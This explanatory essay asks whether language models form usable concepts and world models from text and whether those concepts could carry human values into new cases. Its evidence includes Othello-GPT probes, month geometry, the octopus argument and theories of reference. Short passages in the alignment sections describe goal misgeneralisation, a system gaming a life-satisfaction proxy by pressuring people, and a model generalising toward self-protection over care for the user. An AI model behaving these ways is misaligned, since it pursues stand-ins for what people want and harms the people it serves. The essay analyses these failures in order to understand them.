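# Do language models reason with concepts learned from text, and can those concepts carry human values into new situations?

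## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers adjust the network with worked examples, ratings or rewards until it behaves as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. Researchers disagree about what pretraining leaves inside the network. This matters for safety because some think concepts learned from human writing could carry human values into situations that post-training never covered.

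For example, suppose a man types out his late grandmother's recipe cards and asks an assistant to clean them up before he prints copies for the family. No training example came close to this request, and nobody gave the assistant a rule for it. The assistant corrects the spelling of the ingredients, leaves "bake until the kitchen smells right" as she wrote it, and points out that one card lacks a quantity for the flour rather than making one up. A sensible person would have done much the same, based on a general idea of what such cards are for and what honesty requires when a number is missing.

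At least one leading developer, Anthropic, builds on this hope. It has written that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" to show good judgment in novel situations. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have, also gives a reason to think this is possible. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because so much human text went into its training. Testing that expectation requires defining some terms.

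### Looking inside a network

As a network processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A representation is a pattern in these activations that carries information about something. A concept, such as "tree" or "honest", is a representation that groups cases together and is used in many contexts.

Researchers look for representations with a linear probe, a weighted sum that they fit to the activations to see whether they can read a given fact from them. The probe has to be simple because a deep network might learn to work out the fact for itself, as Andreas (2024) points out in the talk *Language Models as World Models*, and its success would then show nothing about the language model. A probe's score also needs a baseline. Andreas and colleagues gave models instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids, then fitted a probe for the contents of each beaker.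 The probe was right about 76% of the time, but assuming that nothing ever changes is right 63% of the time.

Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers perform an intervention, changing the representation directly and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In a standard example, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when they held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

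Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, build a formal definition out of these tools. Let w be a state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that computes the activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g such that, at least approximately,

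g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world that a person could understand. In the review network, w includes the reviewer and the reviewer's mood, α is the writing of the review, φ(w) is the mood as a human reader would label it, and g reads off a single neuron.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so the definition adds conditions. The model must be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function could extract the same thing directly from the input. It must be "emergent", meaning that the task did not already require it as output. And it should be "causal", meaning that some aspect of the output depends on it. The first condition excludes more than one might expect. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a map of the world's cities inside a language model is weaker evidence than it looks.

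The definition does not depend on accuracy. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, but Li and colleagues see no use in saying it has a model of the game.

### Three things called a world model

Their definition covers the state of things at one moment, but people often use "world model" to mean more than that. Andreas distinguishes three senses of the term, using three ways of representing the solar system as examples.

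A static map is like a printed chart of the planets' sizes and distances from the sun. A reader can use the chart to work out how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury is, although nobody wrote that figure down, but not to work out where the planets will be in three weeks.

A model of change over time is like an orrery, a clockwork device with a crank that moves planets around a sun. Turning the crank gives the date of the next eclipse. But the gears fix the orbits, so you would have to rebuild the device to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places.

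A simulator computes the motion of every body from the laws of physics, so it can answer that "what if" question and any number of others. But it needs far more computation, and far more work to specify where everything starts.

Andreas treats these as points on a scale. In August 2024 he put language models somewhere between the map and the orrery when they produce ordinary text, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. One piece of evidence was that when researchers edited a model's representation to make Sundar Pichai the chief executive of Apple, its representation of Google did not change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it somewhere else.

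The three senses matter for values because different moral judgments require different ones. Recognising a lie may require only a map of who knows what. Seeing that a plan will hurt someone next month requires a model of how things change. Working out what the grandmother would have wanted, had anyone asked her, requires answering a "what if" question.

Other fields use "world model" differently. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition and noted that the term now covers video generators with no explicit notion of action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) discusses a scheme by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners. Li's scheme classifies systems by what they do for an agent, whereas the dispute about language models is over what a text predictor contains.

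### Outer and inner alignment

A model with excellent concepts might still use them for the wrong ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divided this problem in two. Outer alignment means that the training signal rewards what people want, and inner alignment means that the trained model pursues what the training signal rewards.

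Outer alignment fails when developers reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* gives the example of a system that honestly and accurately pursues the goal "improve reported life satisfaction". Such a system might pressure people to choose a higher number on the questionnaire. The fault would lie in the reward, since the system would be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

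To illustrate inner alignment, Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may navigate skillfully to a red object. In the second case, its abilities have carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not.

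The 2019 definition of inner alignment applied only to networks that internally search for outputs that score well on some goal. People have since used the term more loosely. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes inner alignment for language models as making sure they behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations nobody can check.

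### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument about values runs as follows.

1. Learning to predict text gives a network usable concepts, over and above a store of phrases.
2. The network reasons with those concepts, in the sense that they help to produce its outputs.
3. The concepts resemble human ones, including moral concepts such as honesty and harm.
4. Training on a good objective attaches the model's behaviour to those concepts, and not to something that merely accompanied them in the training cases.
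5. Behaviour so attached extends sensibly to cases slightly unlike the training cases.

If all five hold, a developer who gets the objective right can expect the model to behave decently in situations somewhat beyond the examples, as with the recipe cards. A much stronger claim, often called alignment by default, is that even superhuman systems would follow the commonsense implications of their instructions.

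The word "good" in the fourth premise presupposes that outer alignment has been achieved, and the rest of the premise is a claim of inner alignment. The first three premises give the least support to that claim, because an agent can have a concept without acting on it. A fraudster understands honesty very well. Similarly, an agent that enters the maze with a perfect concept of a door also has a perfect concept of red, and having both concepts doesn't determine which one it will pursue.

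Probes provide evidence about the first premise if researchers compare them with baselines and check that the information was not already in the input. Opinion on this premise has been sharply divided. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that text is a projection of the world and that a network learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the models' success largely to approximate retrieval from memorised training data, and Yann LeCun, writing with the philosopher Jacob Browning, held that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, called the experimental findings mixed. Impressive performance does not settle the dispute, as the lookup table example shows, because the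 disagreement is about how a network gets its answers.

The relevant evidence for the second premise comes from interventions and from tests that change the conditions and check whether performance holds up. In one such test, described by Quanta Magazine in 2025, researchers from Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, which suggests it had not been using a consistent street map.

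A network can also build a representation and make little use of it, so even strong evidence for the first premise is not yet evidence for the second. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) arranged the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a list of the fruits met on a random walk of 48 to 80 steps. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. A probe could recover which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without solved examples from other grids in the prompt. But the models answered better with the examples, and deleting the grid information from their activations then hurt their performance more.

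Testing the third premise requires comparing models with people, to see whether a model draws the boundaries of "harm" where people do and makes mistakes on the same cases. Probes are poorly suited to this because the researcher decides in advance which category to look for. For example, Andreas suspects that a model might have one "chief executive of" relation for American companies and another for foreign ones. A probe that assumes a single relation, as people do, would score worse, and the researcher could not tell why from the score.

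Researchers can test the fourth premise by training a model on cases where two goals earn the same reward, then testing it where the goals require different actions, as in the blue door example. Testing the fifth requires measuring behaviour at a stated distance from the training cases, since "slightly unlike" has no fixed meaning. The two failures are easy to confuse because both first appear as bad behaviour in a new situation. If an agent walks past a blue door to a red chair, the fourth premise has failed. If it seeks out doors of every colour but ignores a hatch, the fifth has failed, because its behaviour was attached to the right concept but that concept did not extend to the hatch.

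*Claude's Constitution* gives an example of how attachment might go wrong in an assistant. Suppose developers teach Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person. Askell and Carlsmith worry that the model would generalise from the rule to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. It would then be using human concepts to extend the wrong lesson to new situations. Askell and Carlsmith present this as their current understanding of how training works, and partly for this reason they prefer explained principles to unexplained rules.

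### What "from text alone" can still mean

The leading models of 2026 learn from images as well as text, and through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. If a probe finds a sense of shape or distance in such a model, it may have come from images, and a habit of planning may have come from the rewards. Only two kinds of study can test the claim about text without these other influences. The first uses base models, which have only been pretrained on text. The second uses controlled experiments, in which researchers train a small network from scratch on data they have made or chosen, such as lists of moves in the board game Othello.

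Base models also have drawbacks. Andreas concedes that outside researchers often do not know exactly what the larger ones were trained on. The kind of text matters too. Computer code spells out changes of state much more explicitly than ordinary prose does, and on a harder version of the beaker task, models that had seen code in pretraining did far better than models that had not.

The fourth and fifth premises concern what later training does to a base model, so studying a base model alone can't test them. Reinforcement learning is part of that training, and the amount of it may be decisive. Hubinger thinks that a relatively small amount mostly draws out a persona, a character that the model already learned to simulate from text, but that enough of it on long real-world tasks could produce a coherent agent with its own goals. In November 2025 he judged that models were still largely personas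 but were moving towards becoming such agents. If he is right, the argument from human concepts becomes weaker as developers do more of this training, even if all its claims about pretraining are true.

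## Why would predicting text produce a model of the world?

An old objection to the idea that predicting text yields usable concepts is that text consists of marks, and a system that has seen only marks cannot find out what they stand for. Bender and Koller (2020) argued this in *Climbing towards NLU* with a thought experiment about an octopus.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails.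 Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with actual sticks and bears.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and something outside language, the intentions people can use those expressions to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. The octopus has seen many expressions but none of the intentions, and more messages would only give it more expressions. They make the same point about a network trained on all the Java code on GitHub without any record of what the programs do when they run. They concede that real code collections include tests stating the correct output for a given input, but they count those tests as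 partial contact with the world outside the code.

This rests on what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. If someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, every definition leads only to more characters. Some symbols have to connect to something other than symbols, such as perception or dealings with other people, before any of them can mean anything to the learner. Children seem to need such connections too. Bender and Koller cite Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German, and toddlers who learned a new word from an adult paying attention to the same object as them but not from a voice behind a screen.

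The octopus argument makes one claim about behaviour and another about meaning. The first is that a system trained only on form will eventually respond in a way that shows it doesn't understand. In December 2019 Bender and Koller sent A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears, although their training goes well beyond text. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the octopus's messages would mean anything even if it fooled the islanders forever.

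The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment could give good answers by working out some of the structure of the islands from the messages. They thought that if it didn't know what the messages meant, it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

### How the calendar gets into word counts

In large language models, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They worked mainly with word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model that gives each word one fixed vector (a list of numbers) based only on which words appear near which others. They used text from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles and counted words as near if they were within 16 words of each other.

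For each pair of words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding them together and PᵢPⱼ the probability that chance alone would give. The strength of their association is

M(i,j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is zero for words that meet as often as chance predicts and positive for words that meet more often. Training the embeddings amounts, to a good approximation, to choosing vectors so that multiplying the vectors for i and j together gives M(i,j). A short vector cannot reproduce the whole table of associations, so training keeps the strongest patterns in it. These are the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern that comes back unchanged, except for its size, when you multiply the table by it, and the eigenvalue is the change in size.

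Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January goes with February about as strongly as November goes with December. The intervals also wrap around at the end of the year, so December is one month from January. Every table with these two properties has waves as its eigenvectors: a constant, a wave that rises and falls once a year, another that does so twice, and so on.

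A small example shows how waves become a circle. Number the months from 1 to 12 and suppose that

M(i,j) = 1 + cos(2π(i−j)/12).

A month's association with itself is then 2, with its neighbours 1.87, with months three away 1, and with the month half a year away 0. The rule for the cosine of a difference splits the formula into three products:

M(i,j) = 1·1 + cos(2πi/12)·cos(2πj/12) + sin(2πi/12)·sin(2πj/12).

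So the table contains only three patterns: a constant, a cosine wave and a sine wave. They are at right angles to one another, so each is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of its twelve entries. That sum is 12 for the constant. It is 6 for the cosine wave, because the squares of the cosines average one half over the year, and also 6 for the sine wave. The other nine eigenvalues are zero. As a check, the eigenvalues add up to 24, which equals the sum of the table's diagonal, 12 × 2.

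Taking month i's entry in each pattern gives its vector:

wᵢ = (1, cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)).

The leading 1 is the same for every month, so it doesn't distinguish them. The other two numbers, which come from the pair of sixes, give a point on a circle, and each month is 30 degrees further round than the one before. This puts December next to January, although nobody told the model that the calendar repeats.

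In Wikipedia the association falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows, which adds faster, weaker waves. These bend the circle out of its plane into something like the shape of a Pringle crisp. Karkada and colleagues calculated the curve from the word statistics and found a close match in both the word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and Gemma's activations for it fit the circle only when the context makes clear that it means the month. Years form an open curve because, unlike months, they do not repeat. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, which have a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles.

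### Why deleting the evidence barely matters

Karkada and colleagues set the count of how often each pair of months appears together to the level of chance, as if they had deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, and the circle still appeared in the right order. This suggests that the model has stored more than how often the months appear together.

It reappeared because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" turns up with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word i a favourite time of year tᵢ and letting its frequency at time t be

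P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. Averaged over the year, the association between any two seasonal words then depends only on the gap between their favourite times. The whole seasonal vocabulary therefore has the same circular structure as the months, and the eigenvalues behind it grow with the number of seasonal words. Erasing the months' associations with one another changes only 144 entries of the table, however large the table is, so the main waves hardly move. In practice a few words are enough. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words gave back the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

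Limited space helps a model learn about the world. In the deletion test, each word in a vocabulary of 25,000 had a vector of 1,000 numbers. A model with room for everything could copy the doctored table, zeros included, but one with less room does best to keep the patterns that many words share. Such patterns often come from something in the world that affected all of those words.

This answers part of the octopus argument. The season is a fact about the writers' surroundings, not a word, and it influenced thousands of their choices, mostly in sentences that don't mention it. The octopus could discover in the same way that something on the islands follows a cycle and governs when people talk about rain, ripe mangoes and good fishing, though it would not know that this had anything to do with the sun.

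### From months to maps

The same reasoning applies to places. If the association between two place names falls as the distance between the places grows, the strongest patterns are slow waves across the map. One might rise steadily from west to east and another from south to north, so a weighted sum of a few waves gives a rough longitude and latitude. Adding faster waves sharpens the estimate, much as adding terms to a Fourier series brings it closer to a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r waves the squared error shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about twice as many waves for dates on a timeline and four times as many for places on a map.

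In an artificial table for the 48 contiguous American states, the association between two states depended only on the distance between their centres. The table's main patterns looked much like those in the word embeddings and in Gemma. This may explain why the linear probes in Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) could read coordinates from a model's activations.

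Word associations alone give only a rough map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted probes to ready-made word embeddings for tens of thousands of places. The probes accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with about 88% for the language model Llama-2-7B. Embeddings of Wikipedia entries, which do not confuse places that share a name, reached 79%, but their typical error was about 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama. Most of the success, including Llama's, came from putting places in the right country. Every probe ordered places poorly within countries, and when Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fitting, every probe did worse on it than a constant guess at its average position. The smooth map in the theory is therefore an idealisation, and the probes recover something more like a set of countries in roughly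 the right arrangement.

### Chords, stars and words without a symmetry

Sliding every month forward by one leaves the table of associations almost unchanged. Mathematicians call a change of this kind a symmetry, and a complete set of symmetries a group. Each group has a fixed set of basic patterns, called its irreducible representations. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, proved that any words whose associations have a group's symmetry get vectors built from that group's patterns. The text determines only how strong each pattern is. The calendar result is one case of this rule, in which the patterns are the waves of the worked example.

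For the first new case, Storan and colleagues counted which of the 24 major and minor chords occurred close together in 371 chorales by Bach. Musicians can transpose a chord up or down, or invert it, which swaps major and minor. If both operations leave the associations unchanged, the theory predicts that the major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles. The symmetry accounted for 82% of the variation in the table of associations. The predicted positions had an average similarity of 0.98 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match, and the order around the circles was the circle of fifths, a diagram music students learn. A small neural network trained on chord sequences showed the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.91.

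Earlier in 2026, other researchers had found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and had wondered where the sphere came from. Rotating the sky is also a symmetry, and its basic patterns are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on the surface of a ball. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the predicted order in five of the seven models. They then looked for a source in text and found no trace of the stars' positions in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, where most uses of the names have nothing to do with the sky. Four star-watching guides, totaling about 131,000 words, produced a rough sphere. Its similarity to the real sky was 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the language model Mistral Large 2.

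The result from the guides is weaker than it sounds. Storan and colleagues chose those four from 24 astronomy books because their word counts already tracked true positions in the sky, using a test that about one book in twenty would pass by chance. Four passes is more than we would expect from chance alone, but finding a sphere in books selected this way is not very surprising.

Most words don't belong to a family with a neat symmetry, as Storan and colleagues acknowledge. No operation like transposition turns "honest" into another concept. For moral concepts, the hidden variable is the more promising part of the theory. Whether a character in a story is lying probably affects many of the surrounding words, as the season does. Some of the researchers behind the calendar study had already given a similar account of yes-or-no attributes, like the one that separates "king" from "queen". Nobody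 has yet worked out the case of lying as Karkada and colleagues worked out the calendar.

### Predicting the next step

The theorems cover word embeddings, which are learned from pairs of words. A language model instead predicts the next word from everything before it, and tracking a situation as it changes can help it do this. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines this in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Researchers in Leipzig trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of left, right, up and down moves. Each list came from a walker on a grid who had to reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The networks' input contained at most eight moves at a time and never included a position.

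The best prediction of the next move depends on where the walker is and how many steps remain, not on the order of the earlier moves. All the main transformers predicted as well as possible. Their attention layer, which combines information from earlier in the sequence, turned each move into an arrow, with left opposite right and up opposite down, and took a plain average of the arrows. Multiplying that average by the number of steps taken gives the walker's position. Three numbers (the average horizontal move, the average vertical move and the logarithm of the number of steps taken) accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at that point, although the activations had 32 to 128 dimensions.

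In one version of the grid, obstacles meant that at three different squares the walker could only go up or down, with equal probability. The transformers represented these squares separately, even though they are interchangeable for predicting the next move. According to the grid-walker study, this happened because averaging the moves is an easy way to get the information needed for the prediction, and it also produces the full position. Later layers then turned the position into probabilities for the next move.

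Recurrent networks, an older design that carries a running summary from step to step, predicted just as well. Their activations also contained the position, but mixed with other information rather than laid out separately. So training on prediction favors tracking the state of the world, and a network's design affects how cleanly it separates that state from other information. The setting is somewhat favorable to this conclusion, because the moves determine the position exactly, while stories rarely determine their situations so completely. The researchers also did not test the networks on kinds of walk that were absent from training.

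### Structure and reference

A circle of twelve points fits the months and the hours on a clock face equally well. The model has attached the word "January" to one of the points, but the shape doesn't determine which part of the year that word refers to. You could rotate the circle by any number of months, or flip it over, and it would still fit the year, which gives 24 possible matches. "Ski" helps to identify the winter side, but only for someone who already knows what "ski" means. The problem of the Chinese dictionary therefore remains even when we can see how the entries are arranged.

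*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the arrangement of concepts provides much of what is needed to connect words to things. Models trained separately on text and on images arrange their concepts so similarly that a simple linear map between the two can find the right picture for a word. An octopus that had learned such an arrangement might need only a few glimpses of the islands to connect all its words to things. This is a good reply to the idea that text is no use for learning what words refer to, but a weaker reply to the octopus argument itself, because fitting the map normally takes some known pairs of words and pictures, and the octopus lacks that contact with the world. Such contact also helps where text might seem sufficient. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on pictures of the board along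 with lists of moves, and it predicted moves better and had more robust representations than models trained on either alone.

A more basic doubt is whether a structure represents the world just because it matches it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that matches are common. Some pattern in a frog's neurons may, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. For a match to count as representation, the system has to use it, and the system's success has to depend on how good the match is. Even then, a model might be using a match with the statistics of words, which happen to mirror the world. The kinks at the world wars favour that reading, since they reflect what people write about, not how time passes.

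Williams proposes a way to test whether a model's representations track the world or only the text, using cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could push a model's activations towards the real pattern or the verbal one and see which improves its performance more. But what counts as good performance depends on training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and people kept writing "Warsaw", then "Warsaw" would still be the correct answer for a model trained only to predict text. Ratings for honesty and accuracy favour true answers, so on this account post-training could connect a model's representations to the facts in a way that pretraining alone did not.

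Other philosophers deny that reference depends on anything inside the speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a mistaken sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Kurt Gödel instead. The word refers to Peano because its history of use runs back through other speakers to him. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing, because their marks would have no such history. A language model's words have a history like Luke's, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for them to refer, provided that the model counts as a member of the community of speakers, which they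 do not claim to have proved. Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that some models trained only on text have reference of this kind.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such reference is good for if models might do just as well without it. It seems to add very little to the argument about values. Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him. By the same standard, a model's word "harm" could refer to harm even if the model were very bad at telling which acts are harmful. The third premise, that models' concepts resemble ours, requires models to sort cases roughly as people do, and no theory about the history of a word can show that they do.

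Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the best recent sceptical case in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat and thinks she means that, but what she said was false because she meant the animal. Her intention settles which sentence she uttered. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what the models' sentences mean. They allow that a person can borrow someone else's meaning when repeating an overheard remark, but they consider such cases rare.

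Hattiangadi and Schoubye's weaker premise is that nothing in a model could play the role of an intention. When the context makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's activations for the word group with those for the other months, so the model at least has an internal state that distinguishes the word's two senses. Whether such a state could count as an intention is still disputed. But they accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's output. A model that correctly identified harmful acts would be useful whether or not its sentences had literal meanings.

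*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, using Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a word refers to and its sense, which is how it presents that thing. Representations learned from text may have some meaning if meaning includes sense, but if meaning is only reference, they have none unless something connects them indirectly to the world. The circle of months fits this view well because it captures how the months relate to one another but not what they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided.

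### What text leaves out

Whatever the right theory of reference, a model can't learn a fact by predicting text if that fact makes no difference to the text. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, identical to ours except that its lakes and rivers contain another chemical that looks and behaves just like water. Before the discovery of chemistry, the two planets would have produced the same books, so training on either planet's books would have produced the same model.

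Ordinary gaps in what people write matter more. As the star guides show, a model learns where the stars are only if somebody has written about them in an order that reflects their positions. Text also distorts what it records, because people leave out what everyone knows. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, which are far more common in life than the phrase "four-legged dogs" is in print. Everyday decency may be underreported in the same way, since a kept promise gives people less to write about than a broken one. If the grandmother never wrote down how much flour she used, a model can only estimate the amount from other people's recipes.

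## What has been found inside models trained on text?

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello, because researchers know the exact state of the board after every move and can check a probe against it. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares, such as "F4", in order of play. One move can flip discs several squares away, so a reader has to follow the whole game to know who holds a square.

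In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such records. It learned only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each square was an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that broke the rules from 93% to 0.01%. In another run, the researchers left out every game that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on games the network had never seen was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling stored games.

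They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer, which can combine activations in nonlinear ways, were wrong on only 1.7%.

The untrained network's activations still contain a scrambled record of the moves, so testing the nonlinear probes on them helps check whether the probes were computing the board themselves. The probes got about 25% of squares wrong in this test, so they could not work out the board from the moves alone.

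To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. If a game had left a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black, then let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board has N legal moves, the network's N highest-ranked moves should be exactly those. Across 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Its predictions from before the change averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards. Another 1,000 cases used boards that no series of legal moves can produce, so the network could not have learned the answers from any game in its training. In those cases, it averaged 0.06 errors after the change, compared with 2.59 for its original predictions.

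Editing five layers in turn gave the best results. In one example, the layer after an edit restored the original disc, because later layers also draw on information that the edit did not change. When Li and colleagues defined world models in 2025, they compared the activations to scratch paper on which several layers write the board and several layers read it. A probe can read the board at one layer, but controlling the board may require edits at many. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trained models on several versions of the rules and repeated the editing experiment, reports that changing all eight layers has the strongest effect but may overdo the intervention.

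### Why the linear probes failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT stores the board in a linear form. The form had seemed nonlinear because earlier work labelled discs by colour. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so the relevant fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black.

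A little algebra shows why this defeated the linear probes. For a given disc, let m be 1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. Suppose the activations contain m and t, and a linear probe reports "black" whenever

am + bt + c > 0.

The disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so the probe needs a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0. The disc is white in the other two cases, so the probe also needs a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which give c < 0. No choice of weights can make c both positive and negative. A nonlinear probe can get the colour right by comparing m with t.

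A linear probe can still find the empty squares. About 53% of squares were empty in the positions that Li and colleagues used, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of each piece would score about 76.5% (53 + 47/2). The best linear probes in the two studies scored between 75% and 80%.

When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game scored 61.8%. Editing also became simpler. To change the owner of a disc, they added a fixed vector to the activations at each layer, and the network then made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc instead, it made 0.02 errors. They also found parts of the attention layers that drew information only from the current player's moves and others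 that used only the opponent's, which fits the new labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work that found linear representations of the board even in single-layer networks, though they were stronger in deeper ones.

Some squares are easy to predict without following the game. A square that nobody has played is empty (apart from the four in the centre), and the disc from the latest move belongs to whoever just moved. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore calculates a floor for probe scores from a board where discs never change colour. Only accuracy above that floor is evidence that the network works out the flips. By this measure, the case for a world model in Othello-GPT is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

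The internal board explains only part of what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a simpler method for crowded boards. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions to match it almost perfectly, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and later researchers have questioned how much of its skill depends on the board.

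### Seven more models, and a game with hidden cards

Othello-GPT is a single small network, so the board found inside it might have been a peculiarity of that design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same game records, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the available random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models that had first been trained on ordinary language often did worse. On records of championship games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 5.6% of the time if it started from scratch and 13.6% if it had already been trained on text.

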